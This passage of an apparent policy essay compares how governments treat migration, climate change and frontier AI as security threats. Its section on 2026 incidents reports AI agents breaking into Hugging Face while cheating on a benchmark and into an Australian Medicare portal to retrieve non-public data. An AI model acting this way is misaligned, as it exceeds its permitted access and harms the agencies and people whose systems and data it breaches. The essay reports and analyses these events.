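Senegal and Ghana also received European money and proposals, but they resisted taking back citizens whom European countries wanted to deport, the part that mattered most to many European governments. According to *West African interests in (EU) migration policy*, a 2019 policy brief that Adam, Trauner and colleagues developed into a journal article in 2020, policymakers in the two countries wanted closer ties with citizens abroad and more legal ways to migrate, while outsiders had put cooperation on returns on their agenda.

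Mouthaan interviewed people in Brussels, Dakar and Accra between September 2017 and March 2018 for *Unpacking domestic preferences in the policy-‘receiving’ state*, and found that domestic disputes over the return of migrants shaped how the Senegalese and Ghanaian governments responded. Money sent home by migrants was worth about a tenth of Senegal's national income, and from 2017 Senegalese citizens abroad elected 15 of the 165 members of the National Assembly. Deportees come back to neighbours who know them and to families that may have borrowed to pay for the journey, so a government that helps to deport people is likely to lose votes.

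Such a government can resist without announcing it. European countries generally cannot deport someone without a passport until the home country confirms the person's identity and issues travel papers, and its consulate can be slow to do so. Counting public refusals would therefore understate the resistance.

Both governments agreed with parts of the European agenda. They were worried about armed groups in the Sahel, the region south of the Sahara, so European help with border security suited them. They had reason to cooperate without much payment when a European request matched a concern they already had. Forced returns, however, threatened the income of families who voted, and development aid to the state did not replace that income.

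In 2021 the EU made visas harder to get for citizens of the Gambia, Senegal's small neighbour, because the Gambian government was not cooperating on deportations.

### Charging for the threat

Once a rich country declares something a threat, a poorer one can charge for containing it. Muammar Gaddafi, Libya's ruler, did this openly in Rome in August 2010, when he asked the EU for at least €5 billion a year to stop irregular migration and warned that Europe might otherwise turn into Africa.

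Gaddafi had reason to think the tactic would work. In 2008 Italy had promised Libya $5 billion over 20 years, officially as compensation for colonial rule, in a treaty that also covered migration. Libya then began taking back boats that Italy intercepted, and arrivals by sea in Italy fell from about 37,000 in 2008 to about 4,400 in 2010. In October 2010 the EU offered Libya less, up to €50 million over three years.

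Gaddafi tried again in March 2011, warning that thousands of people would cross to Europe if the rebellion against him succeeded. NATO countries bombed his forces anyway. More than 60,000 people reached Italy by sea that year, although many came from Tunisia after its own revolution. The arrangement with Italy collapsed along with his government, and Italy had to make a new one with the authorities in Tripoli in 2017.

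The American political scientist Kelly Greenhill studied this tactic in *Weapons of Mass Migration* (2010). She found at least 56 cases between the 1951 Refugee Convention and 2006 in which a government or armed group had created a movement of people across borders, or threatened to, to win concessions. She examined several in detail, including Cuba, Haiti and Kosovo. She counted a success when the target changed its policy, reversed something it had done, or paid. By that measure, those making the threat got at least part of what they wanted in 73 per cent of cases and nearly everything in 57 per cent.

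The governments making these threats were usually weaker than their targets, which were most often liberal democracies. Greenhill argues that some citizens of these democracies want migrants kept out and others want the government to honour its promises to refugees, so leaders make concessions to avoid a choice that would anger one group or the other. In 1994 Fidel Castro let tens of thousands of Cubans leave for Florida on rafts, and within weeks the United States had agreed to admit at least 20,000 Cubans a year as legal immigrants.

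The reported success rate is probably too high. A threat that a government made in private and then dropped is less likely to leave a record than one that produced a deal. The partial successes also include cases where the target may have had its own reasons to give way. The tactic can also backfire, as it did in 1999, when Serbia's expulsion of hundreds of thousands of Albanians from Kosovo strengthened NATO's resolve to keep bombing.

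Such a threat is more useful when its target is more alarmed, as with Indonesia's virus samples. A country that offered to host AI developers avoiding regulation elsewhere could use that offer in the same way, but only against governments seriously worried about those developers.

The price Europe pays for cooperation on migration has risen since 2010. In March 2024 the EU agreed a €7.4 billion package with Egypt to run until 2027, made up of €5 billion in loans, €1.8 billion in investment and €600 million in grants. It paid out the first €1 billion of the loans that December. Egypt was short of foreign currency, and European leaders feared that an economic collapse there would increase migration.

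Only €200 million of the grants was specifically for managing migration, and the loans depended on economic reforms, so it is hard to say how much of the money was paid for border control. Egyptian officials often remind Europeans that almost no migrant boats have left their coast since 2016. The reminder is much more polite than Gaddafi's warning, but it gives European governments a similar reason to keep paying.

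### The vote on the migration compact

Several European governments that had asked African states to cooperate on migration balked when the UN proposed a common framework. The Global Compact for Migration set out 23 objectives, including better data, more legal routes, action against smugglers and cooperation on returns. It was not legally binding, and it reaffirmed each state's right to decide its own migration policy.

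The General Assembly endorsed the Compact on 19 December 2018 by 152 votes to 5, with 12 abstentions. The United States, Hungary, Poland, the Czech Republic and Israel voted against it. Those abstaining included Austria, Italy, Australia, Switzerland, Singapore, Algeria and Libya.

Many rich countries, including Germany, France, Britain, Canada and Japan, voted in favour, so wealth does not explain the split any better than it does for AI. The governments that refused accepted the danger of migration more readily than most. Hungary had built a fence along its southern border, and the United States was planning a longer wall. These governments objected to the UN having a say in the response. The American statement called the Compact an attempt to advance "global governance" at the expense of states' sovereign rights. In 2026 Kratsios also used the phrase "global governance" against international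 AI rules.

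## Climate: agreeing on the danger and disputing the forum

The governments that voted against the migration compact wanted to keep the UN out of their border policy. Eleven years earlier, when Britain took climate change to the UN Security Council, many developing countries objected more narrowly. They wanted the UN to deal with climate change, and many expected to suffer badly from it, but they did not want the Council to take charge of it.

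### Britain's debate in April 2007

On 17 April 2007 Margaret Beckett, the British foreign secretary, chaired the UN Security Council's first debate on climate change. According to the record of the *5663rd meeting* (2007), she argued that floods, famine and drought would push people to move and make them compete for food, water and energy, and that the Council already spent its time on conflicts of that kind. She cited a group of retired American admirals and generals who had just described climate change as a threat multiplier, and Uganda's president, Yoweri Museveni, who had called it an act of aggression by the rich against the poor.

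The generals worried about instability, which they expected mostly in poor countries. Museveni, by contrast, accused rich countries, some of which had permanent seats on the Council.

Britain had promised that the debate would end without a resolution or even a summary. Five days before the debate, Deen (2007) reported in *Security Council Accused of Overstepping Bounds* that the G77 still accused the Council of violating the UN Charter by planning to hold it.

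### The G77's three premises

The Group of 77 and China's *Letter dated 16 April 2007 from the Permanent Representative of Pakistan* (2007) contains the formal objection, and several members stated it more bluntly in the debate.

The G77 argued that climate change is a matter of development. The UN Charter assigns peace and security to the Security Council, and economic and social questions to the General Assembly and the Economic and Social Council. Governments had also already adopted the UN Framework Convention on Climate Change in 1992 and its Kyoto Protocol in 1997, neither of which gave the Security Council a role. China's delegate conceded that climate change might have "certain security implications" but said it was in essence a question of sustainable development.

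This is the weakest premise, because a problem can belong to both fields. Panama's delegate reminded the Council that it had debated AIDS in 2000. Ghana, a G77 member, reported that nomadic herdsmen were arming themselves with assault rifles against farmers whose crops their cattle had ruined. South Africa argued more carefully that the effects of climate change did not "as yet" directly threaten international peace, a claim that later events could prove wrong.

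The G77's letter also complained that the UN Security Council was infringing the rights of the wider UN membership. Sudan, speaking for the African states that afternoon, warned against moving matters that concern everyone to a body where a few members can take the final decision, as the Council's record shows. Governments in the climate convention decide by consensus, so a group of poor countries can hold up a text. In the Council, they would need one of the five permanent members to hold up a text for them.

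Venezuela's delegate added that one of those five, the United States, emitted more greenhouse gases than any other country. A permanent member can veto any measure against itself, so compulsory climate measures would in practice apply only to countries without a veto. This is the strongest part of the objection, but it also applied to China, which was on the G77's side, had a veto, and was overtaking the United States as the largest emitter at about that time.

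The last premise concerned who had caused the harm. Under the convention's principle of "common but differentiated responsibilities", all states must act on climate change, but those that have emitted the most and can afford the most must do more. The Kyoto Protocol therefore set binding targets only for developed countries. There is no equivalent principle in security, where the Council normally asks every state to help against a threat, whoever caused it. Egypt's delegate said that developing countries saw the debate as an attempt by developed ones to avoid their responsibilities, and that some governments wanted to replace differentiated responsibility with shared responsibility.

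This charge about motives fits some governments better than others. The United States had signed the Kyoto Protocol and then refused to ratify it. The charge fits Britain and its European partners less well, because only the month before they had promised to cut their emissions by 20 per cent by 2020 whatever others did. But the G77's concern did not depend on bad faith. If governments began to discuss climate change mainly as a common threat, they could stop asking who owed what, even if nobody intended that.

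Congo's delegate shared the group's worries about the Council's powers but, unlike some other members, still wanted the Council to "sound an alarm bell" and leave the rules to other bodies.

### The islands that wanted the Council

The governments most exposed to climate change asked for it to be treated as a matter of security. Papua New Guinea spoke for eleven Pacific island states and compared the dangers they faced to guns and bombs. Tuvalu has no army, and its highest point is four metres above the sea. Its delegate described a "warming war" fought with chimney stacks and exhaust pipes, and asked the Security Council to treat environmental decline as a security issue in itself.

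The islands also accepted that big emitters owed more. Papua New Guinea wanted the Security Council to keep the matter under review so that every country did its part according to its resources. The Pacific states were less satisfied with the existing forums than the rest of the G77 was. The Solomon Islands' delegate complained that climate change appeared there like a comet, in a substantial way once every four or five years. The Pacific states hoped that the Council, as the UN's most powerful body, would put pressure on the emitters. That was optimistic, since the emitters included the Council's permanent members, but the climate convention works by consensus, so the islands could not compel the emitters there either.

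Some of their evidence was poor. The Solomon Islands' delegate attributed earthquakes and tsunamis to climate change, including a tsunami that had killed more than 50 people there two weeks earlier. Australia's delegate pointed out that such disasters have nothing to do with the climate.

In February 2009 the Pacific states circulated a draft General Assembly resolution that called on the Security Council to address the threat, according to the research institute IISD (2009). They had to give up most of that to get a resolution passed. *Climate change and its possible security implications* (UN General Assembly, 2009), adopted without a vote on 3 June, invited the UN's main bodies to do more within their existing mandates and asked the Secretary-General for a report. Nicaragua, speaking for a group that included Saudi Arabia, Iran and Venezuela, called it a compromise (United Nations, 2009).

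Dialogue Earth's *Islands win symbolic climate victory* notes that UN representatives valued the resolution as the General Assembly's first to link climate change explicitly to security. The islands won agreement on a cautious version of their claim by leaving open which body should act on it. Explaining why they had pressed the claim, Palau's delegate said, "We do not carelessly call climate change a security threat." Scientists were telling Palau to prepare for an exodus, and the delegate asked how that differed from preparing for war.

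### The vote of December 2021

By September 2021, the Security Council had mentioned climate change that year in resolutions on Cyprus, Iraq, Mali, Somalia, South Sudan, Sudan and West Africa, according to *Climate Change and Security* (2021) by Security Council Report, a New York organisation that follows the Council's work. But the Council had never adopted a resolution on climate and security in general. Ireland and Niger proposed one, and the Council voted on 13 December.

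The UN Security Council's *Draft resolution* (2021) was mild. It asked the Secretary-General to make climate risk "a central component" of the UN's conflict-prevention strategies, and to report within two years on how climate change affected the countries already on the Council's agenda. It encouraged peacekeeping missions to consider the subject but required no state to cut emissions. It named the climate convention and the 2015 Paris Agreement as the main forums for negotiating the global response. It was close to riskification, since it treated climate change as a hazard for officials to monitor. Researchers at SIPRI, a Swedish peace institute, thought its main purpose was symbolic.

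Twelve members voted for the draft, Russia and India voted against, and China abstained. Russia's vote was a veto, so the draft failed even though 113 states had co-sponsored it. This is an unusually clear case of a failed securitizing move, because the claim, the proposed measure and the refusal are all on record.

Russia's ambassador, Vassily Nebenzia, did not dispute climate change but objected to a general, automatic link between climate and conflict (UN Security Council, *8926th meeting*, 2021). He called this link a "ticking time bomb" because every country feels the effects of climate change, so the Council could use them as a pretext to put almost any country on its agenda. He also said that blaming the weather let Western governments forget colonialism and their own military interventions. Russia, China and India offered a separate draft limited to the Sahel.

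Nebenzia also argued that 80 UN members had not supported the text. That figure counts every state that did not co-sponsor it as an opponent. Two of the 80, Kenya and Viet Nam, had just voted for it.

The United Nations' *Security Council Fails to Adopt Resolution Integrating Climate-Related Security Risk* summarizes China's ambassador, Zhang Jun, as warning against the "securitization of climate issues". He said the draft resolution could give developed countries new excuses to avoid their historical responsibilities, and that the Council should limit itself to specific countries.

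### India's reasons and its record

India had no veto and its vote did not change the result, so its reasons matter more than its vote. India's ambassador, Tirumurti (2021), gave four in *Action on Draft resolution on Security in the Context of Climate Change*. He argued that the Council could do nothing useful on climate that the convention could not. Moving the subject to the Council, he said, would let a few states, several of them the main historical emitters, decide without most developing countries. He also argued that the security debate distracted from money that rich countries had promised and not paid. Finally, he said that explaining wars through the climate oversimplified them, although he accepted that climate change might have worsened some conflicts in the Sahel.

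The first three reasons repeat the case the G77 made in 2007. They were stronger objections to what the Council might do later than to the draft itself, which did not move climate negotiations to another forum.

India's domestic policy is a fair test of whether it doubted the danger when it objected to the forum. Weeks before the vote, Prime Minister Narendra Modi had promised 500 gigawatts of non-fossil energy capacity and half of India's energy from renewable sources by 2030, and net-zero emissions by 2070. The formal pledge India submitted in 2022 was narrower, replacing the target for half of all energy with one for half of electricity-generating capacity from non-fossil sources. India met that target in 2025, five years early. A government that thought climate change was exaggerated would have had less reason to try, though India's reliance on imported fuel and the low price of solar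 power were also reasons to do so.

Other parts of India's record fit a more self-interested motive. Coal still produces more than two-thirds of the country's electricity. At the Glasgow climate conference in November 2021, India insisted at the last minute that governments promise to "phase down" coal power instead of phasing it out, and it succeeded because the conference worked by consensus. The forum that India defended a month later as the fairest was also the one where it could block a text it opposed. India can reply that its emissions per person are less than half the world average. Either motive would explain its vote, and neither implies that India doubts the science.

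### Why the African members voted yes

All three African members of the Council supported the draft, and they had different reasons.

Niger had helped write the draft resolution. Its president, Mohamed Bazoum, told the Council on 9 December that climate change was pushing people around Lake Chad and in the Sahel into fierce competition for scarce resources, the United Nations reported. Niger's ambassador argued that the Council could adopt a resolution on climate even though other forums dealt with it, just as it had adopted resolutions on Covid-19 even though the World Health Organization existed. Tunisia also pointed to the Sahel and had worked to bring subjects such as Covid-19 to the Council.

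Kenya voted for the draft resolution, but *Explanation of Vote (EOV) on the Climate and Security Resolution* (Kimani, 2021) explains that it had declined to co-sponsor because it wanted consensus first. Kimani said that some of the draft's strongest supporters had helped to weaken earlier commitments in Glasgow a month before, and he wondered what they could promise in New York that they could not promise there. He asked the Council to find "the moral courage to also deal with the major emitters". Kimani shared much of India's grievance, but he used it as a reason to ask more of the Council.

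Twenty-six African states co-sponsored the text, including Sudan, which had presented the African objection in 2007. The wars in the Sahel had spread since then, which made the link between climate and conflict easier to believe. The draft also addressed part of the 2007 objection by naming the climate convention as the main forum for negotiations. South Africa and Egypt, which had also objected in 2007, did not co-sponsor it.

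### The American reversals

The United States has changed sides repeatedly. In 2020, during Donald Trump's first presidency, Germany dropped a similar draft because the United States opposed it. In 2021, under President Biden, the United States co-sponsored the text from Ireland and Niger, and its ambassador said that Russia's veto had let the world down.

On his first day back in office in January 2025, Trump ordered the United States out of the Paris Agreement. That September he told the General Assembly that climate change was "the greatest con job ever perpetrated on the world". American diplomats began to oppose climate language in Security Council texts, and in January 2026 Trump announced that the United States would leave the framework convention too. Two permanent members now oppose a resolution like the one in 2021. Russia objects to a general link between climate change and security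 and to the Security Council as the forum, while Trump denies the danger.

These reversals give some support to the G77's 2007 warning, since the Council's climate work now depends partly on who wins elections in one member state. But the convention could not keep the United States as a party either.

The Pacific states, meanwhile, turned to the International Court of Justice, the UN's highest court. In 2023 Vanuatu and its allies persuaded the General Assembly to ask the court what international law requires of states on climate change. The court answered in July 2025 that states have legal duties to protect the climate and may owe reparation if they breach them. Its opinion is not binding, but no government could veto it, and it addressed who is responsible for the harm, which the Security Council drafts had avoided.

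### What the security label changed

Evidence on whether the security framing improved climate policy is mixed. Thomas Diez, Franziskus von Lucke and Zehra Wellmann compared four countries in a 2016 book. They found that talk of climate security helped to justify ambitious policies in Germany, while in the United States it mainly changed military planning. It had some influence in Mexico and very little in Turkey. Germany already had a strong environmental movement and a Green party that had been in government, so the framing may have succeeded there because the public was ready for the policies anyway.

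The American case is a harder test, because the advocates were retired officers, whom sceptics might trust. After they published their report in 2007, the Pentagon began to include climate change in its main strategy documents. Supporters of a 2009 bill to limit emissions also used the security argument, and the bill passed the House of Representatives but never reached a vote in the Senate. Supporters of the country's largest climate law, the Inflation Reduction Act of 2022, gave prominence to jobs and energy costs. The Pentagon's climate planning did not last. In March 2025 Pete Hegseth, the defence secretary, wrote that his department "does not do climate change crap".

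One experiment suggests why the security argument may not win over doubters. In a 2012 study, Teresa Myers and colleagues gave Americans news articles that presented climate change as an environmental, public health or national security issue. The health version was the most likely to make readers feel hopeful, while the security version seemed to anger some of those who already doubted or dismissed the problem. The study measured feelings after reading one article, not votes on a law, and all the participants were American.

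Calling climate change a security issue mainly changed staffing and reports at the UN. The UN mission in Somalia gained a climate security adviser, and the 2021 draft resolution would have encouraged more such posts. The adviser helped the mission but did nothing to reduce the emissions that worried Tuvalu.

### Exposure, responsibility and forum

The four levels of agreement separate governments that a count of votes puts together:

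| Government | Is the danger real? | Is it a security matter? | What remedy? | Which forum? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pacific islands, 2007 | Yes | Yes, a threat to survival | Action by all, according to their means | The Council as well as the convention |
| Niger, 2021 | Yes | Yes, it worsens conflict | The draft | The Council as well as the convention |
| Kenya, 2021 | Yes | Yes | The draft, plus action on major emitters | The Council, by consensus and with reform |
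| India, 2021 | Yes | Only perhaps, in places such as the Sahel | Money, technology and cuts led by rich countries | The convention |
| Russia, 2021 | Yes | Not in general | Help for particular regions | The convention |
| United States, 2021 | Yes | Yes | The draft | Both |
| United States, 2026 | No | No | None | Neither |

India in 2021 and the United States in 2026 both count as "reject", but they would respond to different things. More research on drought and war would probably not have changed India's vote, since its main complaints were about money and who decides. Offering the Trump administration a different forum would not change its position.

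Exposure to climate damage explains much of the support. Pacific and Sahelian governments wanted the Council's attention because they were already losing land or fighting over it. But exposure alone was not enough. Bangladesh told the Council in 2007 that rising seas and melting Himalayan snow could leave millions of its people with nowhere to go, but that climate change was still primarily a development issue. Neither Bangladesh nor Barbados co-sponsored the 2021 draft. A threatened country that expects the most help from climate finance has reason to protect the body that negotiates it.

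Responsibility for causing the harm is a separate ground for refusal, and it applies only partly to AI. Historical emissions are on record, whereas most of the harm that people fear from frontier AI has not happened. A government can still argue that American and Chinese companies build most frontier models, that the United States and China both hold Security Council vetoes, and that the countries creating the danger should bear the cost of preventing it. That is a reason to refuse duties that fall equally on every state, but a poor reason to refuse rules that mainly bind American and Chinese developers, because those rules would put the burden on the countries creating the danger.

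Kenya's president was among the first leaders to sign the 2026 call for control of frontier AI, whose heaviest demands fall on the companies building it. This fits Kimani's 2021 request that the Council deal with the countries causing climate change as well as those suffering from it.

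## When a warning is believed: incidents, experts and messengers

Russia and Ireland voted on opposite sides of the 2021 climate resolution, though both accepted that the climate was changing. Governments still disagree about whether the danger from AI is real, which is the first of the four levels of agreement. Britain began to act on the warnings in 2023, before anything had gone badly wrong. Australia did much less until 2026, when an AI agent broke into one of its government websites.

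### Britain in 2023

In March 2023 the British government published a white paper that promised a "pro-innovation approach" to AI and mentioned existential risk only in passing. In October, with no AI disaster in between, Prime Minister Rishi Sunak gave a speech quoting a statement that ranked the risk of extinction from AI with pandemics and nuclear war.

But Sunak had met the people making the argument. On 24 May he hosted Altman, Amodei and Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind in Downing Street, and the official account of the meeting referred to "existential threats". Six days later all three signed the statement on extinction, as did Bengio and Geoffrey Hinton, another pioneer of the field, who had just left Google to speak freely about the risks. In June Sunak announced the Bletchley summit. He also put Ian Hogarth, a technology investor, in charge of a £100 million AI taskforce. Two months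 earlier Hogarth had written in the Financial Times that companies should slow their race to "God-like AI".

Company heads and independent scientists gave Sunak the same message within a week, so it is unclear which group persuaded him. Critics at the time pointed to a third group, advisers with links to charities that fund work on AI risk. Sunak also had political reasons to listen. Britain had left the EU and was looking for a role in technology policy, and hosting a summit cost British companies almost nothing.

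Sunak's response was modest. He said that AI companies should not be "marking their own homework" and turned the taskforce into the AI Safety Institute, a government body that tests frontier models. He also told the public not to lose sleep over the danger and declined to rush into legislation. Under Salter's test, the budget shows that the government took the danger seriously, but the institute depended on companies agreeing to hand over their models.

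In February 2025, three days after Britain declined to sign the Paris summit statement, the technology secretary, Peter Kyle, renamed the AI Safety Institute the AI Security Institute. Kyle said it would concentrate on dangers such as chemical and biological weapons, cyberattacks and fraud, and would not work on bias or freedom of speech. Some critics thought the new name was meant to please the Trump administration, which disliked talk of AI safety. The government replied that the institute had always worked on security. Both views have some merit, since the institute had studied weapons and hacking from the start, and the biggest change was to the list of subjects it would not cover. The institute also kept working on loss of control, and in July 2025 it launched a fund for research on keeping AI systems to their makers' intentions.

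*The UK's AI Security Institute* (Taylor, 2026) describes a body that keeps Britain in touch with both American and Chinese developments but has to be cautious as calls for regulation grow. One of its two directors, Henry de Zoete, was Sunak's AI adviser in 2023. On 29 November 2026 the directors wrote to the current prime minister, Andy Burnham, and Downing Street published their *Letter to Prime Minister Andy Burnham from AI Security Institute* (de Zoete and Burnikell, 2026) the next day. Three prime ministers, from both main parties, have now kept the institute, which is better evidence of lasting acceptance than any one speech.

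### The incidents of 2026

In April 2026 Anthropic announced that it would not put its new model, Claude Mythos Preview, on general sale because it was too good at breaking into computer systems. The company gave it to selected organisations so they could repair their software first. Nothing had yet gone wrong, but hacking was a danger security agencies already understood. In June the Five Eyes, the intelligence partnership of the United States, Britain, Canada, Australia and New Zealand, said that organisations must act at once against AI-assisted attacks and that assumptions about cyber risk could go out of date in months, according to iTnews' *"Must act now" to counter AI-borne cyber attacks, 'Five Eyes' says*.

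The July break-in at Hugging Face began while OpenAI was running a security test, as Cameron reports in *OpenAI admits its agent went rogue, triggering a major hack* (2026). Alan Woodward, a cybersecurity professor at the University of Surrey, rejected the word "rogue" in Stokel-Walker's *The real danger in OpenAI's Hugging Face hack* (2026): "It was asked to do something, and it did it." The agent cheated while trying to score well on a benchmark.

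In Woodward's account, the episode seems less like a rebellion but not much more reassuring, because loss of control, as Bengio explains it, does not require malice. But a minister who hears "rogue AI" and then learns that the system was following instructions may feel misled and discount the next warning.

The last of the three incidents to become public had happened before the break-in at Hugging Face. On 19 June an OpenAI agent that had been asked to research medical spending failed to get non-public data from one Australian agency and tried another. It broke into the portal that publishes statistics for Medicare, the public health insurance scheme, and retrieved both public and non-public data. Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026) reconstructs what followed from emails and text messages tabled in parliament:

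- By 12 August OpenAI's security team had documented the breach, after reviewing billions of test and training runs.
- On 10 September the company emailed an inbox that Services Australia, the agency that runs Medicare, keeps for tip-offs from the public.
- Staff found the email almost 36 hours later and confirmed the flaw on 15 September.
- The prime minister's office and the national cyber security coordinator heard about it nine days after the email arrived.

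OpenAI said it had found no evidence that the agent saw patients' records. Prime Minister Anthony Albanese disclosed the breach in New York on 23 September, the day of the Security Council's meeting on frontier AI.

Political scientists call an event like this a focusing event. Thomas Birkland, who developed the idea in the 1990s, defined it as a sudden, fairly rare event that is harmful or suggests greater harm to come, and that officials and the public learn of at almost the same time. The breach went unnoticed for twelve weeks, so the focusing event was the announcement. Albanese presented it much as Birkland's definition suggests, saying the direct implications were "minor" but that there might be more serious ones elsewhere.

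### What governments did before and after

Australia had changed its position on AI regulation twice before the breach became public. In September 2024 the government proposed ten mandatory guardrails for high-risk AI. Its National AI Plan of December 2025 dropped them and relied mainly on existing laws, with a new AI Safety Institute to advise. By August 2026 Albanese was promising a "world-leading" AI framework, according to Pulse+IT, an Australian digital health news service.

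The government's plans became more specific after the disclosure. The Straits Times' *Australia steps up response to AI after OpenAI bot breaches health system* (2026) reported on 25 September that laws planned for 2027 might require companies to report breaches. On 10 November ministers announced a dedicated regulator that could penalise companies for refusing independent checks or reporting incidents slowly. According to Information Age's *Australia plots AI crackdown after OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026), they also accepted all 18 recommendations of an official review, including one to consider a new offence for companies that fail to take reasonable steps to stop their models causing harm. The home affairs minister, Tony Burke, said nobody should be able to argue that they "didn't know the computer was loaded".

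| Government | Before July 2026 | By the end of November 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Australia | Mandatory guardrails dropped in 2025, then a general promise of a framework | A regulator with penalties, a duty to report incidents, criminal law under review |
| United Kingdom | An institute that tests models with companies' consent, and a promised law not yet passed | A proposed power to inspect and test AI companies anywhere |
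| United States | Opposition to outside rules, and an agreement to talk to China | The same opposition, and a channel to China for incidents |

The breach did not start the Australian legislation. Pearlman (2026), in *OpenAI Australia data breach reinforces PM Albanese's AI safeguards push*, treats it as support for a campaign that was already under way, and the sequence of events shows at most that it made the plans faster and stricter. A government with a half-written framework can respond to an incident in seven weeks, whereas one without a framework might have issued only a statement.

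Australia did not conclude that AI might end civilisation either. The official review, the Department of the Prime Minister and Cabinet's *Rapid Review into Australian Government arrangements for an AI‑driven cyber incident*, says that advanced systems will probably remain hard to predict, monitor and control. It describes such incidents as "warnings months ago" and "a reality now". It recommends reporting duties, better coordination and incentives for safety, which is riskification. Australia's signals intelligence agency used much stronger language a month after Albanese disclosed the breach. However, The Straits Times' *Australia warns of 'unprecedented' AI threat* (2026) shows that the agency was concerned about foreign governments and criminals who use AI to hack, and that it named groups linked to China, Russia and North Korea.

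In Britain, Labour's 2024 manifesto promised to bind the companies that build the most powerful models, but two years later the party had not passed a law. In mid-October 2026 ministers proposed adding a clause to a cyber security bill. Smith's *Britain is quietly seeking powers over foreign AI firms* (2026), a critical commentary, says the clause would give ministers wide discretion to inspect AI companies and test their systems, wherever the companies are based. In November a parliamentary report, the Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee's *Guardrails for growth* (2026), explicitly cited the incidents. It says that agents breaking out of test environments and into government systems had damaged public trust, and lists ten gaps in British safeguards. But Britain had also changed its prime minister since early 2025, and Breese's *UK wants to lead the world on frontier AI safety*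 (2026) reports that the new government was struggling to agree on how far the rules should go and which risks they should cover.

The United States had more direct knowledge of the incidents than either. OpenAI is an American company, and Hugging Face is based in New York. Two months after the July break-in, Trump was calling the existential threat a "hoax". His government did agree with Beijing on a channel for reporting incidents, but the two leaders had decided on talks in May, before the break-in. American agencies had also joined the Five Eyes warning. So the government took AI-assisted hacking seriously but ridiculed the idea that AI could escape human control.

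The differences between the three countries suggest a pattern, though three are too few to establish one. In Australia, a foreign company's agent had entered a government system, and new rules would fall mostly on foreign companies, whereas an American government would be restraining American companies. The incidents seem to have persuaded governments that were already inclined to regulate, and to have given them a reason to hurry.

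### What counting speeches can measure

The rise in UN General Assembly speeches that mention AI seems to reflect growing alarm. The Assembly's president, Khalilur Rahman, said that 128 delegations mentioned AI in 2026, up from five in 2022, and that more spoke about AI than about climate change or human rights, according to Xinhua's *UN General Assembly concludes general debate* (2026). The UN's technology envoy, Amandeep Singh Gill, counted differently, saying that 135 leaders had raised concerns about AI, up from three in 2017, according to Global Issues' *Bridgetown AI summit to tackle safety as risks outpace capacity to respond* (2026).

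The difference between 128 and 135 is unimportant. The starting year matters more, because the 2022 speeches came two months before OpenAI released ChatGPT that November. Much of the increase therefore reflects the arrival of a widely known product, and some of it would have happened even if no one had warned of a catastrophe.

A government that mentions AI risk may be rejecting the warning. *What Non-Western Governments Said About AI at the UN* (Jahangir and Hendrix, 2026) collects passages from eleven governments. Nigeria's vice president said, "We refuse to surrender our technological future to paranoia." Argentina's president promised not to regulate in advance. Bangladesh's prime minister was worried about an AI divide between rich and poor countries, and Türkiye's president wanted a UN convention. Each of these four counts as a mention. Of the eleven, only Pakistan's foreign minister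 was quoted as taking calls to slow frontier AI seriously. Two journalists chose these short extracts, and the full speeches may contain warnings that they left out.

A government's silence is just as hard to interpret, since a small delegation may use its few minutes to speak about a war or a debt crisis. Some governments have accepted the danger without any incident of their own. According to The News International's *UN security council hears AI warning from tech leaders* (2026), Liberia's ambassador told the Security Council that it could not wait for a total collapse before building common defences, though he also warned against over-regulation.

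A more useful count would record, for each speech, whether the speaker named a severe harm, whether the harm came from misuse or loss of control, and what the speaker asked other governments to do. Even then, it would measure only what governments were willing to say in New York.

### Experiments on officials

Experiments can show whether a message changed anything, because researchers randomly choose who receives it. Hardly any experiments have tested AI warnings on officeholders.

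The closest evidence is a field experiment by the political scientists Daniel Schiff and Kaylyn Jackson Schiff, published in 2023. They worked with an AI policy think tank to email more than 7,000 American state legislators, randomly sending each one expert information about AI policy, a story about a person affected by AI, or a plainer message. They then tracked whether legislators clicked through to more material. Stories did about as well as expertise at getting legislators to engage, which is surprising for such a technical subject.

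This is evidence about how to get a legislator's attention, but a legislator may open a briefing out of curiosity or to argue with it. The messages were also about AI policy in general and were sent before ChatGPT made the subject familiar, so they don't show that a story about a runaway agent would persuade a cabinet today more than a technical report would.

In a 2021 study, Jonas Hjort, Diana Moreira, Gautam Rao and Juan Francisco Santini measured whether evidence changed what officials did in 2,150 Brazilian municipalities. They told a random group of mayors about research showing that reminder letters improve tax payment, and those mayors' municipalities were later ten percentage points more likely to send such letters. Evidence alone therefore changed policy, but unlike licensing frontier AI, the policy was cheap, popular with finance departments and already tried in other cities.

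Officials may also give good news more weight than bad. Eva Vivalt and Aidan Coville gave policymakers at World Bank and Inter-American Development Bank workshops new results on development programmes and asked them to revise their estimates. The policymakers revised their estimates more when the results were better than they had expected. If the same bias applies to AI, warnings are at a disadvantage against promises of growth, although estimating the effect of a school programme is very different from estimating the risk of a catastrophe.

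Campaigners have more direct experience, but no comparison group. By December 2025 the British campaign ControlAI had persuaded more than 100 parliamentarians to support binding rules on the most powerful AI systems, largely by briefing them one at a time. Personal briefings can therefore work on some legislators, but it is unclear how many would have signed anyway, since those who accept a meeting with a campaign are more likely to agree with it, and signing required little of them.

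### Who gives the warning

Many of the people who know most about frontier AI work for companies that sell it, so a government can treat their warnings as expert testimony or as marketing. There is evidence for both interpretations.

One reason for governments to listen to AI developers is that developers have information officials lack. Australia's officials did not detect the June breach, and would probably never have known of it if OpenAI had not searched its own records. PM&C says that developers have the greatest visibility of what their models can do. Developers also sometimes say or do things that run against their own interests. OpenAI disclosed a breach for which Australian experts wanted it prosecuted, and Anthropic turned away customers for Mythos Preview. SDGCounting and Kickert (2026), in *AI at UNGA*, noted with surprise that company heads had told the Security Council they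 were willing to slow down.

People with no commercial stake in AI have given similar warnings, and politicians sometimes prefer to quote them. When South Korea's president, Lee Jae Myung, addressed the Council in September 2025, he repeated Hinton's comparison of AI to a tiger cub that might grow up to devour us, according to the United Nations transcript.

The suspicion also comes from how OpenAI behaved. In May 2023, on the same day he discussed existential threats with Sunak, Altman told reporters in London that OpenAI might leave the European Union if it could not comply with the planned AI Act. He withdrew the remark within days, but Time magazine soon published documents showing that OpenAI had lobbied to soften the Act, which was the regulation closest to passing, even as the company called for regulation in general.

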